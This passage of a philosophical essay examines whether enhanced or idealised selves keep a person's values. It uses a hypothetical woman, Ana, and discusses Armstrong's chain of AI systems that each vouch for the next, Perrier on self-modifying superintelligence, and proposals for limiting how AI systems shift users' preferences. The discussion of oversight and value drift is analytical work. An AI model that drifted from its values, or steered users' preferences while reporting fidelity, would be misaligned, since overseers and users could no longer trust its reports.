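Stuart Armstrong proposed a related method for machines. He assumes that people will build AI systems that improve themselves until they are far beyond human understanding. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) suggests connecting us to the most powerful system through a series of gradually less intelligent minds, each of which could check whether the one above it was trustworthy. We could understand the least advanced mind, which could vouch for the next, and so on up to the most advanced. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong says that this reduces the hard problem of making a machine friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

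Armstrong's chain doesn't require people to follow the most advanced system's reasoning. The system mainly works out what would happen under a particular set of moral rules, and people decide whether they would accept the result. He thinks this suits us, because we are hopeless at predicting the consequences of certain decisions but good at judging those consequences once we see them. Ana at thirty might be unable to follow an argument for publishing her diaries, but she could consider a description of what would happen: her mother would be dead by then, her brother would be hurt for a while, and a historian would learn how people of her time lived.

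The method has drawbacks. According to LessWrong's *AGI chaining*, each system could be only a limited improvement on the last, because its creator would have to understand it, so development would be slower. Armstrong also doubts that the chain would produce anything near the best possible future, because it would learn only from present human values. He calls the method political, because the result depends on what decisions people make along the way and how they make them, and imperfect, because it aims for a very good outcome that doesn't kill us rather than the best one.

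The number of steps matters too, so making them smaller doesn't always make the series safer. Suppose each check is right 99 per cent of the time, mistakes are independent, and nobody ever discovers one later. The chance of making no mistakes is then about 90 per cent over ten checks, but only about 37 per cent over a hundred. Taking fewer, larger steps would help only if the checks stayed as reliable, and checking is harder when the gap between two minds is bigger.

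All the links in Armstrong's chain can exist at the same time, so people can still question the first system after it has vouched for the second, and can disconnect both if they dislike the answers. But Ana's earlier stages are gone, so when she is 130, nobody can ask her 30-year-old self whether this is what she meant.

### Approval before and after

It therefore matters when Ana gives her approval and what she is approving. If she approves the treatments in advance at thirty, her approval carries her own authority but covers only what she expects to happen. If she signs a form saying that she wants to be cleverer and accepts the usual side effects, she hasn't agreed to become indifferent to honesty, because nobody told her that this might happen. If each stage approves the next treatment, that approval is also given in advance, though later stages may know more about what to expect. But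 after fifty treatments, the woman giving approval has already been changed by them.

At 130 she can look back and approve of the whole series. Because she knows how it turned out, her approval is good evidence about questions such as whether the treatments hurt or whether she has had an interesting life, but it is poor evidence about whether she has kept her values, because she judges the change by the values she has now.

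Ana at thirty could also approve of the final Ana. This is the only one of these judgments that compares the two ends of the series directly, so it could reveal a loss of a point a year. But someone would have to show her the woman she was going to become, which isn't possible with real treatments. It is easier with extrapolation, because the original is still alive when the computer describes her extrapolated self, and she can say whether she recognises anything of herself in it.

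But the original Ana may not understand what she is looking at. If the extrapolated Ana has reasons that would take ten years to explain, we could give the original ten years of lessons first, and she might then agree. But she would also change during those years, so the person who agreed would not quite be the person whose approval we wanted. The more teaching she needs, the less we can learn from her approval about the woman who started the lessons. Armstrong's suggestion that people should judge outcomes rather than arguments avoids some of this problem, if she can imagine the outcomes and care about them.

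Carlsmith describes how his own trust might decline along such a series. He imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, copy and change itself, build a civilisation, and then report what it values. Early on, he would be strongly inclined to take the ghosts' advice. As they became more alien, he would still wish them well but would begin to lose confidence in their values. In the end he might have to decide whether to treat their values as his own, which would be more like creating something than discovering a fact. He doesn't name a point at which this happens, and the combined spectrum suggests that he doesn't need to.

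### Approval is cheap

If a process gives you certain values, you will probably be glad to have gone through it, because it led you to pursue what you now think worth pursuing. Carlsmith therefore concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap". Brainwashing could pass the test of later approval, as could many other processes that would produce wildly different values.

He gives the milder example of a machine that produces bliss. People who regularly spend time in it come to think that doing so is the highest good. It affects their brains in much the same way as travel, good food or falling in love, only more strongly. You now care about things besides pleasure, but you know you would agree with these people if you tried it. Their agreement could mean that they have discovered how good the experience is or that they have become addicted, and we can't tell which from their pleasure.

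Small steps avoid part of this problem. At each stage, the person approves a treatment they haven't yet had, so that treatment can't have produced the approval. But earlier treatments may have. Suppose a cautious person tries the machine for one minute, and each day decides whether to add another minute. On the first day, the person deciding has never used the machine, but by the hundredth they have used it every day for over three months.

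We could try to fix this by checking the checkers. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, if they never took a step that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of checking. Any process he describes might contain a mistake that a longer one would remove, and if every checker must first be checked by another, the process can never begin.

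The regress is a serious problem for a theory that defines what is valuable as the output of some perfect process, because it seems arbitrary to stop at a process we could still improve. It is much less serious for Ana, who needs only a check that is better than none. Carlsmith says that his problem isn't finding a process he would be happy to defer to over his present self. An accountant's audit is useful even though nobody has audited the auditor's auditor. Armstrong's chain can also stop somewhere, because it ends with ordinary people and aims only for a very good result.

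### When the treatment changes the judge

A third difficulty would remain even with plenty of checks. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) considers systems that can modify any part of themselves, including the part that determines whether they are still the same. Perrier argues that we can make sense of modifying something only if some structure stays fixed during the change, because otherwise we could not recognise the result as the same system. Perrier calls this structure the supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

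The argument uses operators, which are mathematical rules for turning one state of a system into another. U updates the system. D sorts its parts into categories. R is the system's description of itself, which it builds from those categories. The test is whether the order of the operations matters, and the commutator measures this:

[U, D] = UD − DU.

Here UD means sorting and then updating, and DU means updating and then sorting. If the result is zero, the update left the categories alone, though it may have changed a great deal else. Otherwise, the update also changed how the system tells things apart.

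Suppose that in one week Ana makes ten remarks that aren't the whole truth. She counts six as tactful and four as deceptive, which we can write as (6, 4). Let D be the operation that keeps only the deceptive remarks, so it turns (6, 4) into (0, 4).

Suppose a treatment makes her more honest, and she makes half as many deceptive remarks. Her week becomes (6, 2). Sorting first gives (0, 4), which the treatment then turns into (0, 2). Applying the treatment first and then sorting also gives (0, 2), so the commutator is zero.

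Now suppose a different treatment leaves her remarks unchanged but changes her idea of deception, so that she counts half of the deceptive ones as tactful. Her week becomes (8, 2), and sorting it gives (0, 2). But if we first list the four remarks she used to call deceptive and then apply the treatment, we get (2, 2). The difference, (2, 0), represents the two remarks she no longer counts as deceptive.

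After either treatment, if someone asks Ana how many deceptive remarks she made that week, she truthfully answers two. Only someone with the old list could tell whether she has become more honest or less strict about what counts as deceptive.

Perrier proves that any self-description built from the categories inherits the change in them, unless the effects happen to cancel out. If s is the system's original state, then

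RUs − URs = −[U, R]s.

The first term on the left is the system's description of itself after the update. The second is its old description, carried forward through the update. In the example, if we let R be D, the new description is (0, 2) and the old one carried forward is (2, 2).

Perrier calls self-modification weak if some way of identifying the system survives the update, the sorting and the self-description. It is strong if the update disturbs every category, in which case generally no way of identifying the system survives all three. Perrier argues that a superintelligence as adaptable as people expect would modify itself in the strong sense, and that this casts doubt on the assumption that it would keep its values and commitments. Existing programs that rewrite themselves don't do so in the strong sense, because they leave some of their standards fixed.

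Ana's treatments probably don't go this far either. Her idea of deception might change while her ideas of a promise, a brother and a diary stayed the same, and her friends would still have theirs. The result also doesn't show that a change in categories is a loss. If Ana realised that a salesman can deceive people without saying anything false, the commutator would again be nonzero, although she might understand her old value better. But the result does mean that Ana's report of having kept her values isn't enough to show that she has, even if she is sincere.

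### Judging from the end

Some recent work on artificial intelligence formally makes the final stage the judge. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) is about systems that gradually change what their users want, such as video recommendations and chatbots. Kanwal and Tran don't think designers can prevent such changes, so they propose conditions the changes should meet, including reflective endorsement.

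They write τ for everything that happens to the person over some period, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end of it. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person would be on looking back with those preferences. It is high if they would prefer some version of events that had been readily available. The condition is that

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction we are willing to tolerate. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to find out what the person thinks, which events count as open to revision, and how to combine the answers if someone's short-term wants and deeper values disagree. They also mention that the condition could instead require approval over a longer stretch of time.

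This protects people from some kinds of manipulation. It would count as a failure if someone spent every evening for a year watching short videos and then wished they hadn't. But the formula doesn't include the person's preferences at the start. If Ana lost a point a year until she no longer cared about honesty, she would pass easily, since she wouldn't regret the loss. She would also pass if her treatments had made her delighted with whatever happened to her.

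Kanwal and Tran add a separate condition to deal with this, which they call bounded influence. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have at time t under the system's policy, π, with those they would be expected to have under some baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and d measures distance. The gap must never exceed a fixed limit, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a second limit. The baseline might be minimal interference or, for a system that teaches, what a human tutor would have done.

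They present the limit on each gap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula compares two policies at the same moment rather than one moment with the next, so it limits the total difference that has built up by then. This makes it more useful against slow drift than a limit on speed would be. Suppose that an untreated Ana would have stayed at 100 points for honesty, while the treated Ana loses one point with each yearly treatment. With a limit of two points, the third treatment would break the rule by bringing the gap to three.

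It would not detect random drift at all. If each treatment is equally likely to add or remove a point, Ana's expected score is always 100 and the gap is always zero, even though her actual score will typically end up ten points away. A treatment that made half of its patients much more honest and the other half much less honest would also pass, which is a problem for the defense that a treatment with no overall tendency isn't steering anyone.

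If the baseline is an untreated Ana of the same age, the condition tests whether the treatments have changed her more than ageing alone would have. It allows any change that ageing would have produced, so it doesn't measure how much she has changed since she was thirty. And once Ana has had the treatments, nobody can observe how she would have aged without them.

### Safeguards for Ana

These checks would protect Ana from different things:

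| Safeguard | Would it catch one large change? | Would it catch slow drift? | Would it work if the treatments altered Ana's judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage approves the next | Yes | No | Less and less as the treatments go on |
| Ana at 130 approves the whole series | Not reliably | Not reliably | No |
| A limit on the total distance from Ana at thirty | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an untreated person does the measuring |
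| Ana at thirty approves the final Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can understand what she is approving |

A limit on the total distance seems the most practical for real treatments. Before her first treatment, Ana could write down what she would do in a few hundred situations, and why. For example, she could say whether she would tell her brother that his paintings were bad, and what she thinks of the salesman who deceives people without lying. Each year she would answer the same questions again, and somebody who had never had a treatment would compare her new answers with the original ones. The original answers would be the fixed structure that Perrier says a changing system needs, and Ana's satisfaction with her treatments would not affect the result.

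Suppose the treatments must stop if her honesty score ever moves more than twenty points from 100. If she loses a point every time, they stop after the twenty-first treatment. If the moves are random, there is only about a 7 per cent chance that they will stop during the century. The limit would therefore stop a steady decline but usually allow harmless variation.

Ana could also use the record to correct herself before she reached the limit. Suppose that each year she rereads her old answers and undoes a tenth of the gap that has opened, and the next treatment then pushes her another point in the same direction. The gap grows more slowly each year and never exceeds ten points, because at ten points she would undo as much as each treatment added. This works only if she still wants to undo the gap. If she no longer sees why her younger self cared so much about honesty, she may read the answers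 every year and change nothing.

A fixed record also can't show whether Ana has lost a value or come to understand it better. If she thought at thirty that only false statements could be dishonest, and has since learned better, she will disagree with her earlier answers in dozens of places. The examiner should therefore ask her to explain the differences. If her explanation is too difficult, people who have had a few treatments could pass it on in simpler terms, as in Armstrong's chain, though each of them might get something wrong. If the examiner can follow the explanation, it might show that Ana still cares about what her younger self cared about. If no untreated person can follow it, untreated people will have to decide whether to let her continue without knowing whether she still cares about those things.

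## The authority of a better-informed self

Even if Ana's values at 130 differ somewhat from her values at thirty, her younger self may have good reason to listen to her older self, who has seen more and reasons better. A self's authority is how much weight the original has reason to give its judgment, whether or not that self also has standing to decide.

### Judges who know both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better than others in kind, not just in strength or duration. To compare two pleasures, he proposed asking people who know both. The better one is the one nearly all of them prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to. Mill thought these judges would prefer the pleasures of the intellect to those of the body. He concluded that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is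 because he knows only his own side of the question.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) says this test helped inspire a family of theories in which a person's good depends on what they would want if properly informed.

Ana at 130 seems well qualified to be one of Mill's judges. She lived for thirty years without any treatment, so she has known her younger self's pleasures as well as her current ones. But she may no longer be able to enjoy the earlier ones. Suppose Ana at thirty loves detective novels because she never guesses the murderer. At 130 she works it out by the tenth page and finds the rest dull. She is a good judge of how dull the book is for someone like her, but her younger self wanted to know how enjoyable it is for someone who can't guess the murderer.

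Mill said that people who have known the higher pleasures and later settle for the lower ones do so only after losing the ability to enjoy the higher. The same explanation could apply to someone who moves from the lower pleasures to the higher. Ana may prefer mathematics to detective novels because she has lost the ability to enjoy the novels. If so, she is no longer a competent judge of both.

Sometimes the experience a person needs to judge their options also destroys their ability to judge them. Sobel points out that it is hard to see how anyone could know what all their possible first kisses would be like. After trying many, they could no longer experience a kiss the way someone who has never kissed anybody does.

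Ana could still remember the suspense, or watch somebody else read. Similarly, parents can tell that a baby enjoys dropping spoons, although they wouldn't enjoy it themselves. When they hand back the spoon, they are considering what is good for the baby, not whether they prefer spoons to crosswords. If we want an enhanced Ana to judge for her younger self in the same way, we have to ask her what is good for that self, instead of Mill's question about which pleasure she prefers.

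### Lonnie and the glass of milk

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts from the fact that wanting something doesn't make it good for you, because you may want it only out of ignorance or confusion. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances. We then ask this improved person, whom Railton calls A+, what he would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual situation. The answer identifies A's interests, and whatever satisfies them is good for A, though it may not be morally good.

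Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but still wants Lonnie to want them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but already wants clear liquids. He drinks them and feels better, while Lonnie remains listless.

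Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because improving someone can change their interests. Lonnie-Plus presumably doesn't want more information, because he already has it all, but Lonnie might still gain from talking to a pharmacist. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes Railton's indirect question as a way to avoid the "conditional fallacy", the mistake of defining a fact about someone by what would be true under certain conditions when those conditions would change the fact. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned to love proving theorems. The informed self would like a difficult problem to work on, but we can learn very little from this about what would be good for the labourer.

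Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. The same facts explain the recommendation. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the relevant physics and estimates a one-in-five chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The estimate is right because of how uranium behaves, and it has no effect on that behavior. On this view, Lonnie-Plus has authority because he is accurate about what is good for Lonnie. Lonnie should drink because he is dehydrated, and he needs an adviser only because he can't detect this himself.

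Shemmer objects that Railton hasn't given the informed adviser any standard to apply. If the adviser wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of wanting that self to suffer, rather than conclude that hard work was good for it. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because a benevolent person wants what is good for others, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

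Railton has a partial answer. He asks A+ what he would want if he had to take A's place, and few people give malicious advice that they expect to follow themselves. But Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set aside his present desires when he imagines being A. He calls this a measurement problem, because giving someone the knowledge and abilities needed to identify their interests may disturb the psychology we wanted to examine. Lonnie-Plus needs to know little more than a doctor does to advise Lonnie about drinks, so the disturbance could be small. Giving Ana the abilities she would have after a hundred treatments would disturb her psychology much more.

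Railton also relies on small steps, but he uses them to show that there is a definite answer to what A+ would want. We can often say how a person's desires would change if they learned one new thing, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a large change in belief can consist of many small ones. If the order of the changes makes no difference, which he admits is a big "if", we might be able to extrapolate all the way to A+. Even if this works, it shows only that A+ would have definite wishes for A, not why A should care about them.

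### Being informed and being moved

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) starts with cases in which learning something seems to improve a person's desires. A thirsty man no longer wants the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher becomes less keen to be a lifeguard after learning that lifeguards earn less than philosophers.

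Two intuitions support the theories that generalise from such cases. The first, about motivation, is that what is good for a person must connect with what moves them. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle similarly says that the goals by which we judge the success of someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. The second, about knowledge, is that informed motives are better than uninformed ones.

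In Loeb's examples, a single piece of news satisfies both intuitions. The thirsty man hears one sentence and immediately has the better-informed motive himself. Enhancement can satisfy one intuition without the other. Suppose that Ana, at thirty, has saved enough for either a small house by a lake or a course of enhancement treatments. A computer calculates that after a hundred treatments she would advise her present self to forget the house. The extrapolated Ana knows all about the lake, but she also knows a kind of music with forty simultaneous melodies, and nothing else in her life compares with it.

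The extrapolated Ana's preference is based on more information than Ana has now. But when the computer plays Ana some of this music, it sounds like traffic to her, and learning more facts about it won't make her want it. Having a brain that could follow all forty melodies might make her want it, but she can get such a brain only by taking the advice.

The advice may still appeal to a motive Ana already has. If she loves music and hates to think that she is missing any, she will want to find out what the extrapolated Ana can hear. But if she has never cared for music and wants the house because her friends live nearby, she is choosing between a motive that moves her and a better-informed one that doesn't. Loeb's examples don't help with this choice, because in each of them the person who receives the information comes to share the better motive.

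### An adviser who is nobody in particular

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of all the lives a person might lead, including how each would look to the person leading it. She calls the imaginary person with this view the Ideal Advisor, and doubts that the actual person would always have reason to care what the Ideal Advisor wanted.

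Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, illustrates the problem with a woman who makes her friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how they feel, and may therefore want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wish may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

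The argument assumes that something can be good for a person only if the fact that she would want it under the right conditions matters to her as she is. Rosati doesn't apply this condition strictly. According to Shemmer, she doesn't think the adviser has to be the same person as the original in the ordinary sense. It is enough for the adviser's point of view to address the concerns that led the original to want a wider view. If Ana wonders whether her remarks about the paintings are hurting her brother, an adviser with more empathy can tell her, and she has reason to listen because she wanted to know. If she has never wondered, and wouldn't mind hurting him, it is harder to explain why the adviser's sympathy for him should matter to her.

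Rosati also argues that these theories can't properly help someone decide what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her present motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Ana is blunt but wishes she were kinder, an adviser can take this wish into account. The reply doesn't cover ideals that only the improved Ana would have.

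Rosati's other objection is that no single person could be fully informed in the way these theories require. We can set it out in four premises:

1. The adviser must know what each possible life would be like for the person living it.
2. To know this, the adviser must be able to see that life as the person living it would.
3. Some lives make people so different that nobody could see both in this way at once.
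4. To judge which life is better, the adviser must compare them from a point of view of its own.

If all four are true, the adviser's task is impossible. Norlin cites Rosati's contrast between choosing an ice cream and choosing a life. You have the same tastes whether you order liquorice or peach. But someone choosing whether to become warm and attentive to other people or stubbornly insensitive to them is choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change character completely, and might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

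Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also suggests weakening the first premise, so that the adviser knows everything the original could know rather than everything there is to know. This would rescue Lonnie's adviser, because Lonnie could have learned about dehydration himself, but it wouldn't help an enhanced Ana, whose claim to be heard rests partly on knowing what her younger self couldn't have known.

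The second premise is also doubtful. A midwife who has never had children may know more about childbirth than a woman who has had one child, at least for recommending a hospital. Some people have also lived two very different kinds of life and can compare them. A woman who was painfully shy until thirty and sociable afterwards needn't become shy again to say which she prefers. Her comparison is imperfect, since she makes it as a sociable woman, but it isn't worthless. Some advisers can therefore be better than others even if none is perfect.

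### Limits and pity

Sobel's earlier article, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), makes a similar argument by considering how an adviser might acquire all the necessary experience. The adviser could live the possible lives one after another, but the earlier ones would affect how the later ones felt, as with the first kisses. Or the adviser could forget each life before beginning the next and remember them all at the end, but someone who remembered thousands of lives at once would be very unlike any of the people who had lived them. Shemmer thinks that Sobel's and Rosati's arguments succeed against Railton's view as stated, but that a more restricted version escapes them.

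Sobel also raises an objection that applies even if the adviser could remember everything without difficulty. Murphy (1999) quotes his claim that the limitations we remove from the adviser help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". Suppose Ana keeps a photograph of her grandmother because she is afraid of forgetting her grandmother's face. An adviser with a perfect memory would not have this fear, and so would have no use for photographs.

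Railton's indirect question deals with part of this objection. The adviser knows that Ana forgets faces and can recommend keeping the photograph for that reason. But the adviser may see the photograph only as an aid to memory, and recommend exchanging it for a longer and sharper film of the same woman. Ana may not want the film, because she has come to love the photograph itself, which she would never have done with a perfect memory.

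In the same article, Sobel raises the possibility that an ideal self might find the actual person's life not worth living. Someone used to understanding everything might think of becoming an ordinary human as we think of severe brain damage, and might prefer death. Railton's view would then seem to imply that death was good for the ordinary person, however much they enjoyed their life.

The adviser in this story compares the original's life with its own. A concert pianist might say he would rather die than lose the ability to play. We don't conclude that people who never learned the piano would be better off dead, because they haven't lost what he is afraid of losing. Ana at thirty hasn't lost an enhanced mind either. If we ask the adviser what it would want in Ana's place, it has to imagine living her life without any memory of a better one. It may fail, as Railton concedes, but that failure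 of imagination wouldn't show that anything is wrong with Ana's life.

If a treatment could turn Ana into the adviser, an adviser who pities her could recommend the treatment, which is more obvious advice than death. This reply is weaker if no such treatment exists and the adviser is only a computer's description. Even then, Ana has her own evidence about whether her life is worth living. She may be wrong, for instance if she is depressed, but to overrule her the adviser would need a reason that bears on how her life goes for her, such as an illness she doesn't know about.

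### Why improve anyone's desires?

All these theories have to explain what is wrong with the desires that people already have. David Enoch made this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel discusses at length. Enoch compares improving a person's desires to repairing a watch. You might clean your watch and charge its battery before relying on it, because you want it to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, you would have no such reason to repair it.

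Many defenders of informed desire hold that desires resemble this second kind of watch. As subjectivists, they think things are good for a person because the person wants them in the right way. Enoch asks why informed desires should count for more than uninformed ones if there are no independent values for desires to get right. He concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but this gives absurd results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie. Informed desires give more plausible results, but the best reason for relying on them seems to assume the independent values that subjectivists deny.

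Enoch considers other reasons and rejects most of them. A theory based on informed desires may match our convictions about what is good for people, but so could many invented theories, and a theory needs more in its favour. The philosopher David Lewis observed that people who are unsure what they want try to imagine their options more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent answer to find. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that Railton and several other prominent defenders of informed desire had done so.

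Sobel himself replies that we inform people so that their desires concern the real options. Ice cream tasters might rinse their mouths between flavours and taste them in a different order each time, so that each taster finds out what each flavour is really like. The organisers needn't have any idea which flavour ought to win. Similarly, someone who longs to marry her high school sweetheart may be picturing a happy marriage that the two of them could never have, in which case she doesn't desire the marriage she would actually get. The independent fact here is about what the marriage would be like, and subjectivists can accept such facts.

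Sobel also denies that advice based on informed desires has to be alienating. Parents tell a child to try something because the child might like it, and visitors ask locals which restaurants are good because they expect to agree once they have eaten there. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again emphasising that these theories usually privilege some of our actual responses over others.

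Even if Sobel is right, his reply is a better argument for giving people more knowledge than for making them more intelligent. The organisers rinse the taster's mouth to find out what the ice cream is like for her. If they gave her a new tongue with ten times as many taste buds, they would find out what it was like for somebody else. Some increases in ability are like rinsing. If Ana can't keep three mortgage offers in mind at once, a better memory would help her see which one she wants. But a brain that let her enjoy forty melodies at once would be like the new tongue. Sobel's reason for informing people doesn't explain why the desires she would have with such a brain should override her present ones.

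In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith raises a related doubt about other improvements. In his example, Denny knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined the lives more vividly, he would give the money away. Carlsmith asks what justifies imagining things more vividly, or consulting someone when they are calm rather than emotional, if there is no independent truth to discover. Denny could also imagine the piano vividly. Sobel could reply that Denny should imagine both options accurately, but this doesn't settle how much each should influence him.

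### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith suspects that philosophers also underestimate how strange a fully informed self would be. They write as if an ordinary person could become fully informed with fairly modest changes. He thinks a being that knew so much would be more like a god. He imagines a version of himself, called galaxy Joe, whose brain is the size of a galaxy and uses its computing power as well as possible.

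Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world. Enormously complex patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines that seem in some strange sense to be flowing. They are computing something Joe has no concept of, in a format he has no concept of either. Galaxy Joe admits that he can't explain its appeal to Joe as he is now. He supposes it is a bit like happiness, and tries comparing it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no.

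Now suppose Joe can create either this world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass. He feels drawn to the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. But Joe can't tell from this whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious that he can't see, or has turned into a creature whose values have nothing to do with his. Carlsmith allows that galaxy Joe may not be numerically the same person as Joe, but doubts that this matters, since a defender of such procedures could appeal to psychological continuity instead. Continuity doesn't answer Joe's question, though, because a long enough chain of continuous changes could lead to either kind of creature.

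Carlsmith then applies the same idea to animals. We could ask what an ant would value if it had full information and a mind as powerful as galaxy Joe's. The resulting being would have opinions about how things should go, but it would be strange to treat them as what the ant truly values. Carlsmith also asks whether you should consult the nearest galaxy-brained former Fido when deciding whether to put down your dog Fido. He extends the question to rocks and eggs, asking, "If I were an egg, would I be rotten?"

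He describes this as a hazy suspicion rather than a precise objection. One reply is that people, unlike dogs, already ask what they would think if they understood more. Joe sometimes asks this about his own choices, so he is continuing that project when he consults a wiser version of himself. But few people who wish to understand more have also wished to love a computation they can't describe. Their project may justify consulting a somewhat wiser adviser, but not galaxy Joe.

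The case of Fido also suggests a better kind of adviser. A vet knows far more than Fido about kidneys and can tell whether he is in pain. She uses this knowledge to serve the interests he has as a dog, without needing to ask what he would want if he were vastly more intelligent. Lonnie-Plus is useful to Lonnie for much the same reason.

### Choosing whom to heed

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that "your counterfactual self does not bind you", so the friend could reject that self. Even if he would become like Voldemort under conditions he had thought ideal, he would still have to decide how to respond to that fact.

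Carlsmith reaches this conclusion partly by imagining someone who follows the opposite rule. Suppose you believe that you should do whatever you would do if you had full information, and one day you get it. Under the rule, you should now do whatever you would do. But you would try to do what you should, so the rule is circular and gives you no answer. At some point a person has to choose without looking up what a better version of them would choose. Carlsmith thinks that people make such choices all along, and partly create their values by doing so.

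He therefore recommends treating improved selves as possible advisers. Joe can listen to as many as he likes, including some who did not develop from him, and defer to each as much as he chooses.

Carlsmith accepts that people make mistakes about how to get what they already value, so Joe could still go wrong, for example by appointing whichever adviser flattered him most. If he wants the puppies to be happy and ignores a warning that the grass is poisonous, he fails by his own standards. He is free to choose only where his present values leave a question open, or where he is deciding whether to exchange them for new ones.

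The conclusion also depends on Carlsmith's assumption that no independent values exist. If some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, galaxy Joe may be better at recognising them, and Joe could be making a serious mistake by refusing to listen. But Joe would still need some reason to believe that galaxy Joe had become better at recognising what is valuable, not just more intelligent.

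### Advisers who can explain themselves

Joe's difficulty would be much smaller if galaxy Joe could explain himself. Shemmer argues that an adviser should never give advice that the original couldn't reasonably accept even in principle, because that would be an imposition, not advice. He allows advice whose justification the original can't follow, as long as somebody the original has good reason to trust could follow it. For example, Ana may be unable to check a proof that her pension fund will run out of money, but a friend who is an actuary can.

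Shemmer also describes a fully informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert would want the original to convert too, but it may be unreasonable for the original to do so for that reason alone. Even if the convert reports every fact he has learned, the original may still see no reason to share his faith.

Suppose the extrapolated Ana can explain her advice with a reason that Ana would accept after a few minutes, which Yudkowsky would call a short-distance wish. The extrapolated Ana's authority then hardly matters, because Ana can judge the reason for herself. Ana needs blind trust when neither she nor anyone she trusts can follow the reason.

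Blind trust is sometimes sensible. Patients take pills they don't understand from doctors whose other patients have recovered. But they can recognise recovery, and they wanted to recover before they met the doctor. Galaxy Joe could earn a similar record by correctly predicting the weather for a thousand days. Joe would then have good reason to believe him about tomorrow's rain, and probably about poisonous grass. The record would give Joe no further reason to believe that the flashing mirrors matter more than puppies, because predicting rain doesn't test whether galaxy Joe still cares about what Joe cares about. Galaxy Joe could offer to make Joe see for himself, but Joe's approval would then be weak evidence in favour of the process, because the process would have produced it.

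Carlsmith seems to feel this difference in his own case. He usually imagines his travelling ghost working alone, unable to copy or change itself. It isn't much smarter than he is and can't understand anything he couldn't. He trusts it more because of these limits, since he feels he knows what he is dealing with. It has seen a great deal that he hasn't, such as how his actions affect people far away, but he could understand its reasons if it gave them.

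Ana at thirty could treat advice about her diaries in the same way. The extrapolated Ana might report that publishing them would upset her brother for a month and then bring the two of them closer. Ana can't check this, but she should take it seriously if the extrapolated Ana has often been right about people, because she already cares about her brother. If the extrapolated Ana instead reports that privacy doesn't matter, for reasons no unenhanced person could grasp, Ana learns what she would think after a hundred treatments but still doesn't know why she should think it now.

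## Enhanced selves that disagree

Joe only had to decide whether to listen to one improved self, galaxy Joe, but most people probably have many possible improved selves. Ana could become more intelligent in different ways, and the resulting versions of her might give her opposite advice about her diaries.

### The order of improvements

Intelligence is made up of several abilities, including memory, reasoning, imagination and an understanding of other people. A clinic that wants to improve all of them has to choose which to improve first. Suppose fifty of Ana's hundred treatments are for memory and fifty are for empathy.

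If the memory treatments come first, she spends fifty years remembering every unkind thing her brother has said without understanding why he said it. She stops seeing him and learns to rely on nobody. When the empathy treatments begin, she understands him, but by then she has arranged her life around her independence and values it more than any relationship. If the empathy treatments come first, she realises that her brother is unkind when he is ashamed of himself, and the two become close. By the time her memory improves, she has fifty years of friendship to remember as well as the insults.

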